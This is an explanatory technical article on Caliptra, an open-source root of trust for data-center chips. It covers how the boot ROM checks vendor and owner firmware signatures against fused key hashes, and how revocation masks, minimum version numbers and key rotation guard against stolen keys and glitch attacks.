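# Caliptra, the open-source root of trust for data-center chips: vendor keys, owner keys and revocation

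## What Caliptra is, and who counts as vendor and owner

Caliptra is an open-source security block that chip designers build into data-center chips, such as those in processors, graphics cards (GPUs), network cards, and storage devices. It gives the chip a cryptographic identity, checks the first firmware that Caliptra runs after power-on, and signs reports of what the chip booted. Engineers call such a block a root of trust because every later security check depends on it, so its correct behavior has to be assumed. Caliptra takes up a small part of the whole chip, which is called the system on a chip (SoC). *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure blog, put the complete design at 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62 percent of them in cryptographic accelerators and key storage.

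Two parties sign Caliptra's firmware: the company that makes the chip (the vendor) and the party that operates it (the owner).

### Why a chip needs a root of trust

A server chip runs several layers of firmware before any operating system starts. That firmware sets up memory and clocks, opens or closes debug ports, and loads the software above it. An intruder who replaces it can hide from everything that runs later, including the operating system's own checks, because the altered firmware controls what the operating system sees.

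The first check therefore has to rely on things an intruder cannot rewrite: ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon at manufacture, and fuses, which are bits that can change from 0 to 1 but never back. It also relies on cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called the hash. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and it is infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. In a public-key signature scheme, the signer keeps a private key and shares a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

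Suppose a company makes a GPU and burns a hash of the company's public key into the chip's fuses at the factory. When a server later powers the GPU on, it loads a firmware file that contains the public key and a signature. The ROM hashes the key, compares the result with the fuses, and then uses the key to check the firmware's signature. If an intruder alters the firmware, the signature check fails. If the intruder also signs the altered firmware with a different key, the signature check passes but the key's hash doesn't match the fuses. Firmware that passes both checks can check the next piece of firmware in the same way, forming a chain of trust up to the operating system. Caliptra's actual procedure has more keys and checks but follows the same basic steps.

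Before Caliptra, Microsoft, Google, HPE, Dell and others put a separate security chip in each server, according to *Caliptra*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter article on semiconductors. A reasonably skilled person with the server on a bench can bypass a separate chip. One way, described in the project's main specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is to insert a device called an interposer on the wires between the security chip and the memory it checks. A root of trust inside the SoC has no such exposed wires. The Open Compute Project, a community of data-center operators and hardware suppliers that share designs, also gave a commercial reason. Confidential computing, which protects a customer's data while a machine is processing it, requires each chip to prove that it is trustworthy, and existing roots of trust differed from product to product.

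Caliptra works when a system powers on or a task starts, and it takes no part in the high-speed data processing that follows.

### Origin and releases

SiliconANGLE's *Open Compute Project announces Caliptra, a new standard for trust in hardware* (2022) dates the public announcement to October 18, 2022, at the Open Compute Project's summit in San Jose. SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft, Google and AMD made the announcement and that Nvidia joined later, but the Open Compute Project's launch statement names all four and quotes an Nvidia director. SemiAnalysis understood that Microsoft and Google each wanted a different root of trust in their suppliers' silicon, and that AMD pushed for a common one because it faced both requests.

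In December 2022 the project joined the CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation consortium for open hardware. The Open Compute Project kept the hardware specification, while the consortium took over the firmware and the register-transfer-level (RTL) code, from which engineers synthesize the circuit (CHIPS Alliance, 2022). Anyone may build Caliptra into a chip, but control of the project is less open. According to a CHIPS Alliance slide deck, *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies make up the technical committee, settle major technical issues by a three-quarters vote and license the Caliptra trademark.

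The dates of the first three releases below come from that deck's roadmap, and the date of 2.1 comes from the announcement by CHIPS Alliance (2025).

| Release | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation, owner authorization |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Faster hardware for elliptic-curve and LMS signatures |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | The Caliptra Subsystem with a second microcontroller; ML-DSA signatures on firmware |
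| 2.1 | October 2025 | ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for exchanging keys; key management for self-encrypting drives |

LMS and ML-DSA are signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers. An intermediate version, 1.2, added signed manifests for other firmware on the chip. It needed no new hardware because its runtime firmware works with the circuits of 1.0 and 1.1. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* gives no date for version 1.2.

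That list ends at version 2.1, and version 2.2 is on the way. CHIPS Alliance (2026) scheduled two talks about 2.2 for October 15, 2026, one on loading firmware over USB and the other on wider testing of the hardware code. Neither topic involves the signing keys.

### The parts in boot order

Caliptra has its own small processor, physically isolated from the chip's other components. At every stage of its work, it authenticates and measures code. Authenticating code means checking its signature and stopping if the check fails. Measuring code means hashing it and recording the hash for later reporting, whatever the hash is.

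The ROM runs first, deriving the chip's identity keys from a secret held in fuses and then authenticating and measuring the Caliptra firmware. That firmware has two parts, the first mutable code (FMC) and the runtime firmware. The FMC is a small program that the vendor can replace, unlike the ROM. It hashes the runtime firmware, derives a new key from that hash and issues a certificate for the key. It then passes the key and certificate to the runtime firmware, but not its own secret. The runtime firmware stays active for as long as the chip is on. It stores measurements, verifies signatures for other parts of the chip and signs attestations, the reports by which a chip proves to a remote party what it booted. The operator can replace the Caliptra firmware while the machine runs, which the specification calls a hitless update.

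Version 2.0 added the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), a second microcontroller for the vendor's chip-specific firmware. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra @ OCP Global Summit 2024* (2024) described a plan in which the MCU initializes the chip, controls resets and enforces security policy, but relies on Caliptra for all cryptography. The MCU's ROM starts at the same time as Caliptra's, but the MCU's runtime firmware can't run until Caliptra authorizes it.

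### Passive mode and subsystem mode

How much Caliptra controls depends on how the vendor builds it in. In passive mode it sits beside the vendor's own security engine. The boot sequence in CHIPS Alliance's specification runs as follows:

1. Power-on logic starts the SoC's ROM and Caliptra's ROM, and the SoC's ROM waits for Caliptra's ready signal.
2. The SoC's ROM fetches the first piece of firmware. If this is Caliptra's firmware, the SoC's ROM hands it over, and Caliptra's ROM authenticates, measures and starts it.
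3. If it is any other firmware, the SoC's ROM measures it, deposits the measurement in Caliptra and runs it.
4. Each piece of firmware then fetches, authenticates, measures and executes the next, depositing each measurement in Caliptra before the new code runs.

Caliptra enforces a signature check only on its own firmware. For everything else in passive mode, it records the measurements the SoC sends, so the record is accurate only if those measurements are. The specification's threat table includes an SoC that sends manipulated measurements but lists no mitigation. Caliptra's ROM can hold at most eight measurements before the runtime firmware starts, and an SoC that exceeds this limit must disable attestation until the next full reset.

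In subsystem mode, Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole SoC. A management component on the server board streams in the Caliptra firmware, which Caliptra's ROM authenticates, measures and activates. Caliptra then authenticates and measures the SoC manifest, a signed list of the other firmware images that may run on the chip. Next, it authorizes the MCU's firmware before letting the MCU execute it. The MCU then fetches the chip's remaining firmware and uses Caliptra to authorize each image. In this mode Caliptra can keep a bad image from running, as long as the MCU's firmware requests authorization, whereas a passive Caliptra could only record the image.

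According to CHIPS Alliance's release list, versions 1.0 and 1.1 support only passive mode, while 2.0 and 2.1 support either mode. A chip with Caliptra 2.1 may therefore still use it in passive mode, where it controls only its own firmware, so a buyer has to ask which mode the vendor chose.

### Vendor and owner

The vendor, which some Caliptra documents call the manufacturer, makes the chip and signs its Caliptra firmware. During manufacturing, it programs the hashes of its public keys into fuses. It also issues each chip's identity certificate, chooses between the two modes, and supplies the chip-specific firmware for the MCU.

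The owner operates the chip and is usually a cloud provider. It adds a second signature to the same Caliptra firmware. According to CHIPS Alliance, the vendor signs to vouch that the firmware is genuine, and the owner signs to ensure that the device receives only updates the owner has authorized. The owner can therefore hold back a version that the vendor has approved. But Bryan Kelly, a Microsoft firmware engineer quoted by SemiAnalysis, said that a cloud company cannot run Caliptra firmware that it alone has signed, because the manufacturer's signature must always be there as well.

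Caliptra ties a chip more tightly to its vendor than to its owner. Hashes of the vendor's keys are in the fuses from the factory. Caliptra takes the owner's public key from the firmware image at each cold boot (a start from power-off), keeps it in memory until the power goes off, and includes it in the chip's attestation. It rejects firmware from a different owner only if the SoC also supplies a hash of the owner's key from fuses. The looser tie to the owner suits hardware that changes hands, because a second-hand buyer becomes the new owner while the vendor stays the same.

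A company that designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centers is both vendor and owner. Google and Microsoft, for example, both planned to put Caliptra into chips they designed. A customer who only rents time on a GPU is neither vendor nor owner and does not sign anything.

### Lifecycle states

A chip does not leave the foundry with its fuses already burned. CHIPS Alliance defines three lifecycle states:

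- Unprovisioned: the fuses are blank. Engineers use this state for development and early testing. With no vendor key hash in the fuses there is nothing to compare a key against, and Caliptra skips some key checks.
- Manufacturing: the vendor is programming the fuses, including the secret from which the chip's identity derives.
- Production: all of the factory fuses are in place. This is the state of a chip in service.

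A separate bit records whether debugging is locked. An open debug port lets an engineer halt Caliptra's processor and inspect its registers, which would defeat most of the protections above, so Caliptra counts as secure only when debugging is locked and the chip is in the manufacturing or production state. Before a production chip is unlocked for debugging, the hardware erases Caliptra's secrets and replaces them with well-known debug values, so the chip cannot be mistaken for the same chip in normal service. Returning to the locked state requires a cold boot.

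Caliptra receives both the lifecycle state and the debug state from the surrounding SoC, where a hardware circuit designed by the vendor must drive them. A fault in that circuit could put a finished chip into a state with weaker checks.

### Which attackers the design addresses

The threat model in CHIPS Alliance's specification ranks attackers by tools, access and expertise. A physical attacker has unrestricted access to every pin, connector and port of the chip, and may probe signals, vary the supply voltage, aim electromagnetic radiation at the package, pour liquid nitrogen over it or heat it above 100 °C. A remote attacker may exploit flaws in any software interface. For the most valuable secrets, the model assumes that the attacker already controls all replaceable code on the SoC, including Caliptra's own firmware, so only the ROM and the circuits are left to protect those secrets.

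Attacks that require removing the package lid are out of scope, including cutting into the chip with an ion beam and placing probes on its internal wiring. The table of threats does include an invasive reading of the fuses that hold the chip's identity secret, with shielding of the fuse block as the remedy. But the project makes no general claim to withstand attacks by a laboratory that opens the chip.

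The table lists glitching as the threat to the vendor's keys. Glitching briefly disturbs a processor's voltage or clock so that it skips or garbles an instruction, such as the one that compares a key with the fuses. It requires only a "proficient" attacker, the middle rank, below "expert". The listed defenses are to repeat critical decisions, check fuse values for errors before using them, and monitor the chip's electrical environment. The specification leaves part of this to the vendor, because it strongly recommends but does not require countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis, and it leaves physical design protections and factory security out of scope. Two chips with identical Caliptra code can therefore differ in how well they resist the same attack.

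## How the chip checks the vendor's signature at boot

A finished Caliptra chip stores a single 384-bit hash of its vendor's list of keys, which the vendor burns into the fuses at the factory. The list itself arrives with the firmware, along with everything else the check needs. At each cold boot, the ROM hashes the list and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, the list is the one the vendor committed to at the factory, so the ROM can use a key from it to check the vendor's signature.

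### One hash in place of many keys

The chip's fuses hold a hash of the vendor's keys instead of the keys themselves to save space. CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for version 2.1 allows a vendor four elliptic-curve keys of 96 bytes each. Because the vendor also signs every image with a post-quantum scheme, the specification adds either 32 LMS keys of 48 bytes each or four ML-DSA keys of 2,592 bytes each. Storing all these keys in full would take 15,360 fuses with LMS or 86,016 with ML-DSA, while the hash takes 384 in both cases.

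OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, stores its keys in full. According to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*, the Earl Grey chip keeps eight keys in 464 bytes of one-time-programmable memory. Four are elliptic-curve keys and four are for SLH-DSA, a post-quantum scheme with very short public keys. The manufacturer locks this memory at the factory because an attacker who could still burn bits might turn a stored key into a weaker one that passes the memory's integrity check. OpenTitan considers this attack unlikely to succeed.

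The same attack works even less well against a hash. A typical 384-bit hash contains about 192 ones, and a burned fuse cannot return to 0. To make the fuses match a different list of keys, an attacker would need a list whose hash has a one in every position that is already burned. Only about one list in 2¹⁹² has such a hash, so finding one is infeasible. Sabotage is much easier. If the fuse memory still accepts programming and has no error correction, burning one extra bit leaves a value that no known list matches, and the ROM rejects all firmware from the next cold boot onward.

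The vendor has to choose every key before burning the hash, because adding or replacing a key later would change the list and therefore its hash. In subsystem mode, the vendor may be able to switch to a new list later by burning its hash into an empty slot and selecting that slot. According to CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, a reference table for the MCU's ROM, that ROM copies the vendor hash from a "selected slot" of the fuse memory, which implies space for more than one hash.

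### The layout of a firmware file

A Caliptra firmware file contains a firmware manifest, followed by the first mutable code (FMC) image and the runtime firmware image. The manifest has three parts. The sizes below are the sums of the field sizes in the 2.1 ROM specification.

| Part | Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 16,588 | Key descriptors, the public keys in use, the vendor's and owner's signatures |
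| Header | 156 | Hash of the table of contents, key slot numbers, version, certificate dates |
| Table of contents | 208 | For each image: hash, size, position, load address, entry point, SVN |

The vendor's list of keys takes the form of two key descriptors in the preamble, one for each signature algorithm. A descriptor starts with four bytes that include a format version and the number of valid keys. After that comes one 48-byte hash for each key slot. The elliptic-curve descriptor has four slots and the LMS descriptor has 32, so their sizes are:

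- elliptic-curve descriptor: 4 + 4 × 48 = 196 bytes
- LMS descriptor: 4 + 32 × 48 = 1,540 bytes

A vendor that uses ML-DSA fills only four slots, and the rest of the 1,540 bytes stays empty.

The descriptors contain only hashes of keys, and a hash cannot verify a signature. The preamble therefore also contains the full public keys that match the signatures on this file, one for each algorithm, and their slot numbers. CHIPS Alliance calls these public keys the active keys.

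### The checks in order

Before the check can start, the firmware has to reach Caliptra. In passive mode, the SoC writes the file into a shared memory called the mailbox, records its length and issues a download command. In subsystem mode, Caliptra's ROM pulls the file into the mailbox from the interface over which the server board streams it. Once the download command arrives, the ROM stops accepting other commands. It then works through the following checks:

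1. **Descriptors against the fuse.** The ROM hashes the two descriptors together and compares the result with the vendor hash fuse.
2. **Active key against its slot.** The ROM hashes the active elliptic-curve key and compares the result with the hash in the slot that the manifest names. It does the same with the active post-quantum key.
3. **Revocation.** The ROM looks up both slot numbers in the revocation masks and stops if the vendor has disabled either key.
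4. **Signatures over the header.** The ROM hashes the header and uses the active keys to verify the vendor's two signatures. It verifies the owner's signatures over the header as well.
5. **Table of contents against the header.** The ROM hashes the table of contents and compares the result with the hash in the header. It also checks that the firmware's SVN is not below the minimum in the fuses.
6. **Images against the table of contents.** The ROM hashes the FMC and compares the result with its entry in the table of contents, then does the same for the runtime firmware.

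If any check fails at a cold boot, the ROM writes an error code to a register for fatal errors and does not start the firmware.

After a warm reset, during which the chip keeps its power and memory contents, the ROM doesn't check the firmware again. For a hitless update, the ROM goes through the whole sequence and also checks that the vendor's key slots, the owner's keys and the FMC match the values it saved at the last cold boot. A hitless update can therefore replace only the runtime firmware, and a vendor that wants to start signing with a key from a different slot has to wait for a cold boot. If the update fails a check, the ROM discards it and restarts the firmware already in memory.

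### Why a signature on the header is enough

The vendor signs only the 156-byte header, but the signature protects both images because the header contains the hash of the table of contents, which contains the hash of each image. Changing one byte of the runtime firmware changes its hash, so the table of contents and the header would have to change too, which would invalidate the vendor's signature. The hashes use SHA2-384, so an attacker can't get around this with a different image that has the same hash.

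Each entry in the table of contents gives the address at which the processor starts executing the image. An attacker who could change that address might make the processor start in the middle of genuine code, for example just after a security check, without altering the code. Check 5 would also catch this change, because the hash covers the whole table.

CHIPS Alliance chose a signed header to reduce the number of signature verifications during boot. The ROM verifies the vendor's pair of signatures and the owner's pair once each, and the remaining work is hashing. If the two images were signed separately, the ROM would have to verify both pairs twice.

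The preamble is by far the largest part of the manifest, and it is unsigned because it can't contain a signature over itself. It doesn't need one, since the fuses protect the descriptors, the descriptors protect the active keys, and an altered signature fails verification. A separate fuse setting fixes the post-quantum algorithm for the chip, so an attacker can't switch the ROM from ML-DSA to LMS by changing the algorithm code near the start of the preamble. The post-quantum descriptor also has its own key-type byte, which the vendor hash covers.

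### An example with real values

Another revision of CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 ROM specification works through the hashes for a set of test keys. Suppose a vendor has built a chip that uses those keys, with LMS as the second algorithm, and has signed a firmware file with the keys in slot 2 of each descriptor. Slots are numbered from 0, so slot 2 holds the third key in each descriptor.

The two descriptors total 196 + 1,540 = 1,736 bytes. The ROM hashes them and gets a value beginning b17ca877 666657cc. The vendor hash fuse contains the same value, so check 1 passes.

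The ROM then takes the active elliptic-curve key from the preamble. The key's hash, which begins f397ba45, matches slot 2 of the elliptic-curve descriptor. The active LMS key's hash, which begins 7e08a494, matches slot 2 of the LMS descriptor. Bit 2 is still 0 in both revocation masks, so neither key is disabled. The ROM can now trace both public keys to the fuses, and it uses them to verify the vendor's signatures over the header. It then hashes the 208-byte table of contents and finally the two images.

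Caliptra stores these hashes in groups of four bytes and reverses the order of the bytes within each group, so f397ba45 appears in the file as 45ba97f3. The vendor hash follows the same convention. If a vendor copied a hashing tool's ordinary output into the fuse memory without the reversal the reference code requires, the chip would reject that vendor's own firmware. Vendors can use CHIPS Alliance's worked values to test the process before putting any chip through it.

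### Four images that fail

Suppose an attacker wants the chip to run altered firmware. The attacker can read everything in the genuine file, including the public keys and signatures, but doesn't have the vendor's private keys.

| Bad image | What the attacker does | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped descriptor | Replaces the vendor's descriptors with lists of the attacker's own keys and signs with those keys | Check 1: the hash no longer begins b17ca877 |
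| Unlisted key | Keeps the genuine descriptors but puts in the attacker's own key as the active key for slot 2 | Check 2: the key's hash is not the one in slot 2 |
| Bad signature | Keeps the descriptors and active keys, changes the header and attaches a made-up signature | Check 4: the signature doesn't match the header |
| Altered image | Keeps the entire manifest and changes only the runtime firmware | Check 6: the image's hash is not the one in the table of contents |

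The altered image gets furthest through the checks, but each attempt to fix it makes the file fail at an earlier one. If the attacker writes the new image's hash into the table of contents, the table no longer matches the header, and the file fails at check 5. If the attacker also updates the header, the vendor's signature no longer matches it, and the file fails at check 4. To produce a valid signature, the attacker has to use a different key, which fails at check 2 unless it is in the descriptor. Adding it to the descriptor changes the descriptor's hash, and the file fails at check 1 because the attacker can't change the fuses to match.

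A file that an attacker has signed with stolen vendor keys can pass every hash and signature check, and so can a genuine old release with a flaw that the vendor has since fixed. Only the revocation masks and the SVN can stop these files, and only after someone has burned the relevant fuses.

### How version 1.1 differed

In version 1.1, the vendor hash covered the public keys themselves. According to CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for that generation, the manifest carried all four elliptic-curve keys and all 32 LMS keys, a total of 1,920 bytes. The ROM hashed these keys, compared the result with the hash in the fuses and selected the active key by its number. It did not need to check the active key separately, because the fuse hash already covered the full key.

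Version 2.0 introduced the descriptors, as CHIPS Alliance's ROM specification for that release shows. The large size of ML-DSA keys probably explains the change. In the old layout, a manifest with four ML-DSA keys would need 10,368 bytes for those keys alone. The new layout needs 4,132 bytes for a 1,540-byte descriptor and one full key. It saves no space for LMS, because an LMS public key and its hash are both 48 bytes long.

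The new layout in 2.x also hides the vendor's reserve keys by including only a hash of each public key that the vendor has not yet used. A version 1.1 manifest exposes all of the vendor's public keys from the first release on. An attacker with a quantum computer could in principle work out an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, but not from a hash of the public key. The hash therefore protects a reserve key until the vendor first signs with it, provided that the vendor hasn't published the public key elsewhere.

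The two generations are incompatible at this step. The same set of keys produces a different fuse value in each, and the manifests start with different markers, "CMAN" in 1.1 and "CMN2" in 2.x. A vendor that moves a product line from the first generation to the second therefore has to build separate firmware files for the older chips.

### Where the documents disagree

The 2.x documents contain a few contradictions, the most consequential of which concerns the ML-DSA descriptor. One revision of the 2.1 ROM specification gives it four slots, or 196 bytes, followed by 1,344 unused bytes. The revision with the test keys gives it 32 slots, of which 28 contain zeros. The layouts are equivalent, because 28 slots of 48 bytes take up 1,344 bytes. But someone building a chip or signing tool from the first version might leave the unused bytes out of the hash and burn a value that the ROM will never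 match. The worked example by CHIPS Alliance shows that the hash covers all 1,736 bytes, including the zeros. For the ML-DSA test keys, the hash begins 30399676.

The main specification and the ROM specification also differ on the owner's key. The main specification describes the owner hash as covering a list of owner keys, so that an owner can change keys without changing the hash. The ROM specification allows only one elliptic-curve key and one post-quantum key. The worked example again supports the ROM specification, because the data structure it takes from the code holds a single pair of keys totaling 2,688 bytes.

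A smaller contradiction, over the algorithm setting's value for LMS, is harder to resolve. The ROM specification assigns one bit of the setting to ML-DSA and the other to LMS, which would make the value for LMS 2. The reference table for the MCU's ROM gives 3, which is also the manifest's number for LMS. A vendor that writes its own code for this setting should check the value against the released ROM code.

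### Glitches during the check

An attacker who can't forge a signature may try to glitch the processor so that it skips a comparison. The number of comparisons the attacker has to disrupt depends on the check.

Checks 2 and 4 involve both of the vendor's keys, so an attacker who substitutes keys or forges signatures has to defeat both the elliptic-curve comparison and the post-quantum one. Check 1 is a single comparison that covers both descriptors. If a glitch makes the processor skip it, the attacker can supply new lists, and the attacker's own keys and signatures then pass the later vendor checks. (If the SoC supplies a hash of the owner's key, the attacker has to get past that as well.) Check 6 may be the most attractive target, because the attacker can leave the manifest and its genuine vendor and owner signatures untouched. The processor then has to skip only one comparison, between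 the altered runtime firmware and the hash in the manifest. The second signature algorithm, which CHIPS Alliance added to protect against quantum computers, therefore does little against a glitch at check 1 or check 6.

Protection at those points depends on how carefully engineers wrote the ROM and built the chip around it. Of the defenses in CHIPS Alliance's threat model, repeating critical decisions is the most directly relevant to a skipped comparison, because skipping a single instruction is then not enough to bypass the check. In the threat model, CHIPS Alliance also calls for audited boot code to defend against attempts to bypass the version check and load an outdated image.

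The ROM's signature functions also return their results in forms that give some protection against glitches. The function for ML-DSA returns the hexadecimal value AAAAAAAA for a valid signature and 55555555 for an invalid one. These values differ in all 32 bits, so a glitch that flips a few bits can't turn one into the other. Elliptic-curve verification recalculates a 384-bit number from the signature, the key and the header's hash, and compares it with a number in the signature. Caliptra's function returns the recalculated number instead of a yes or no, and a random disturbance is very unlikely to produce the right number.

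These checks protect the chip only if the vendor builds the right ROM into it. Each Caliptra release also includes a "fake ROM" for testing designs in simulation, where a normal boot would take too long. The fake ROM skips firmware verification unless the tester turns it on. In the production state, the fake ROM runs only if someone has set a particular enable bit, but the vendor still has to make sure that the normal ROM goes into the silicon.

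### How the fuse values reach Caliptra

Other parts of the SoC read the vendor hash from the fuses and copy it into one of Caliptra's registers at the start of the boot. Caliptra's ROM compares the descriptors with this copy, so all six checks depend on a step that takes place outside Caliptra.

In subsystem mode, the MCU's ROM delivers the fuse values to Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* describes the sequence. The ROM releases Caliptra from reset and waits for a signal that Caliptra is ready to receive the values. It then reads the non-secret fuses, including the vendor hash, the revocation masks, the minimum SVN and the choice of post-quantum algorithm, and writes their values to Caliptra's registers. The vendor may add chip-specific steps just before the ROM reads the fuses. In passive mode, the vendor's SoC design must deliver the values.

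If this step delivers a different hash, Caliptra accepts firmware from whoever holds the keys that correspond to that hash. Every check passes, and Caliptra has no second copy of the hash to compare it with. A remote party might notice the switch, because Caliptra includes the vendor's key in the measurements it reports, but the firmware is already running by then.

Deliberate changes to the vendor hash are more dangerous than accidental ones. If a random fault corrupts the hash on its way to Caliptra, it no longer matches any list of keys and the chip doesn't boot. To get malicious firmware accepted, an attacker has to replace the hash with a specific 384-bit number, which is difficult with a glitch alone but easy for anyone who controls the code that copies the hash.

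The revocation mask is more fragile than the hash because only one burned bit stops the ROM from accepting a key that the vendor has disabled. If a glitch turns that 1 into a 0 during the copy, the disabled key works again until the next cold boot. The reference design stores some settings redundantly. For example, *ROM Fuses* by CHIPS Alliance shows three copies of each bit in the two-bit algorithm setting. A vendor that writes its own copying code needs to protect the mask at least as well as the hash.

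## Revoking vendor keys and blocking old firmware

The signature checks at boot accept firmware signed with stolen vendor keys, and they also accept genuine old releases with known flaws. Caliptra has separate fuses to handle these cases. Revocation masks disable individual vendor keys, and a minimum security version number (SVN) blocks older releases whose SVN is below it.

### The revocation masks

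A revocation mask is a group of fuses with one bit for each key slot. The ROM specification by CHIPS Alliance defines three of them:

| Mask | Bits | Slots |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve keys | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| ML-DSA keys | 4 | 0 to 3 |
| LMS keys | 32 | 0 to 31 |

If bit n of a mask is 1, the ROM rejects any firmware that specifies slot n for that algorithm. A blank mask leaves every key enabled. Burning bit 0 of the elliptic-curve mask changes it from 0000 to 0001, which disables slot 0 and leaves the other three enabled. The vendor can burn the bits in any order, so it can revoke a reserve key it has never used, for example because a backup copy has gone missing.

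Revocation doesn't affect the vendor hash, because the revoked key's hash stays in its descriptor.

Every firmware image needs a valid elliptic-curve key and a valid post-quantum key, so a chip runs out of usable keys once either revocation mask is full. A vendor that uses LMS has 32 post-quantum slots but still only four elliptic-curve slots. LMS probably has more slots mainly because each key can sign only a limited number of times, so a vendor may need to replace a key that hasn't leaked.

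### Rotating from slot 0 to slot 1

Suppose a vendor signs its firmware with the elliptic-curve key in slot 0 and the ML-DSA key in slot 0. It keeps both private keys on one signing server, and an intruder copies them. If a chip's SoC doesn't supply a hash of the owner's key, the intruder can now make firmware that the chip will accept, using a home-made owner key for the owner's signatures. The vendor and the operator can shut the intruder out in five steps:

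1. The vendor takes the reserve keys for slot 1 out of storage, changes both slot numbers in the firmware header from 0 to 1, and signs the new header with the reserve keys. The code itself can stay the same. The owner has to sign again too, because its signatures cover the same header.
2. The operator copies the new image to the place from which each machine loads its firmware at power-on.
3. The operator restarts each machine from power-off and confirms that the chip has booted the new image. Both slots are still valid at this point, so machines with the old image keep working alongside the updated ones.
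4. The operator burns bit 0 in the elliptic-curve mask and bit 0 in the ML-DSA mask.
5. At the next cold boot, the ROM reads the new masks and from then on rejects everything signed with the stolen keys.

The trial restart in step 3 is the only way to check whether the new image boots while you can still fall back to the old one, though the specification doesn't prescribe it.

Step 5 also blocks every genuine release signed with slot 0. If an operator might want to go back to one of those releases, the vendor has to re-sign it with slot 1 first.

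The slot numbers and masks for the two algorithms are independent. If the intruder had copied only the elliptic-curve key, the vendor could have moved that key to slot 1 and kept ML-DSA in slot 0. The intruder couldn't have forged anything in the meantime without the ML-DSA key, so the vendor would have had time for a careful rollout. This is a good reason to keep the two private keys in different places. For LMS, CHIPS Alliance recommends creating the keys on several hardware security modules in different regions. (A hardware security module is a device that stores private keys and signs with them internally.)

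### What happens if the fuses come first

Suppose the operator reverses steps 2 and 4, burning bit 0 while a machine's storage still holds the old image. At first, the chip keeps running the firmware it already has, because the hardware locks Caliptra's copy of the fuse values after power-on and the lock survives a warm reset.

At the next cold boot, the SoC delivers the new mask, and the ROM finds slot 0 disabled and stops with a fatal error before any Caliptra firmware runs. If the operator restarts one machine as a test, the mistake does little harm. But if no machine restarts until a power failure months later, every chip with the premature burn fails at the same time.

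These chips can still boot an image signed with slot 1, which remains valid. How easily they can get one depends on the mode. In subsystem mode, the operator can replace the file that the server board's management component streams in and then restart the chip. The ROM also reports the failure in status registers that the management component can read. In passive mode, recovery depends on whether the vendor has provided a way to rewrite the storage while the chip is down. Recovery is hardest when the chip is the server's main processor, because an update tool that runs on that processor can't start.

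The correct order also has a drawback, because the stolen keys keep working until the operator has burned the fuses and restarted the chip, and distributing an image to a large fleet takes time. An operator who skips the trial restart shortens the exposure but risks an outage.

Some designs make it harder to do these steps in the wrong order. To revoke the first key on IGX, NVIDIA's computing platform for industrial and medical equipment, an operator adds a revocation setting to a boot configuration file and then rewrites the boot image using the second private key, according to NVIDIA's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key*. The same procedure therefore installs both the revocation instruction and the re-signed image.

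### Why rotation needs a cold boot

A hitless update can't move a running chip from slot 0 to slot 1, because the update's slot numbers must match those the ROM saved and locked at the last cold boot. CHIPS Alliance's only explanation for the rule is that the key must be the same one as at cold boot.

This probably matters because of how the chip builds its identity. At cold boot, the ROM mixes the slot numbers and the vendor's keys into the secret from which it derives a key pair for the FMC. It signs a certificate for that key pair and erases the private key it signed with. If a hitless update could switch to slot 1, the FMC would keep an identity derived from slot 0, and the ROM would have no key left to certify a new one. The main specification by CHIPS Alliance gives this reason for the related ban on hitless updates of the FMC. A new FMC would need a new identity, and keeping the necessary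 private keys in the chip after boot would create a vulnerability.

A chip that booted from slot 0 therefore accepts only updates signed with the slot 0 keys until its next cold boot, even if the vendor has already switched to slot 1. If an urgent flaw turns up during the rotation and the operator can't restart the machines yet, the vendor has to sign the fix twice, once with the slot 1 keys for the machines' storage and once with the stolen slot 0 keys for the chips still running.

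While slot 0 is still accepted, an attacker who has stolen only the vendor's keys can't install malicious firmware with a hitless update, because the update also needs the owner's signatures. Signing with a new owner key wouldn't work either, because that key wouldn't match the one saved at cold boot. The main risk is a cold boot before the operator has burned the masks, on a chip whose SoC supplies no owner hash.

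### The last slot

A vendor with four elliptic-curve key slots can revoke three leaked keys and still sign with the fourth. If the fourth key also leaks, the vendor's options depend on whether the ROM enforces the last bit of the revocation mask.

The ROM specification has four mask bits for four slots and applies the same rule to all of them, including the last. Some other secure-boot designs exempt the last key. NVIDIA states that the last key on IGX cannot be revoked, so the system can always boot an image signed with it. Digi, a maker of embedded computer modules, describes a design with four keys in which the last, key 3, cannot be revoked. Caliptra's ROM could contain an exception that its specification omits, so a vendor should check the image-verification code in the ROM release it builds into silicon before it writes a plan for handling leaks.

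If the last slot is revocable, the vendor can revoke a leaked fourth key, but this permanently disables the chip. With all four bits burned, no firmware can pass the revocation check, so the chip stops working at its next cold boot. The vendor can't add a fifth key because the vendor hash fixes the list of keys. An operator's mistake or an attacker with access to the fuses could also burn all four bits.

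If the last slot is not revocable, no combination of mask bits can leave the chip without a valid vendor key. But if that last key leaks, the vendor can't revoke it, and a thief could use it to sign firmware for as long as the chip exists. Raising the minimum SVN wouldn't help because the thief can choose any SVN. The chip's remaining protection would be the post-quantum signature, if that key is still secret, and the owner's signature, if the SoC supplies the owner's hash from fuses. The vendor should therefore keep the key in slot 3, the last slot, offline and sign with it only after revoking the other three.

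A vendor that doesn't know which rule applies has to plan for the worse outcome in each case. It should guard the last key as if that key could never be revoked, and restrict access to the fuses as if burning four bits would destroy the chip.

### Sixteen lists of keys in the Subsystem

Chips with the Caliptra Subsystem may have far more keys than a single list can hold. The reference fuse map for version 2.1.1 in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* has space for 16 vendor hashes, numbered 0 to 15. Each hash has its own post-quantum algorithm setting and three revocation masks. If a vendor fills all 16 positions, the chip can accept up to 64 elliptic-curve keys over its lifetime, along with 64 ML-DSA keys or 512 LMS keys.

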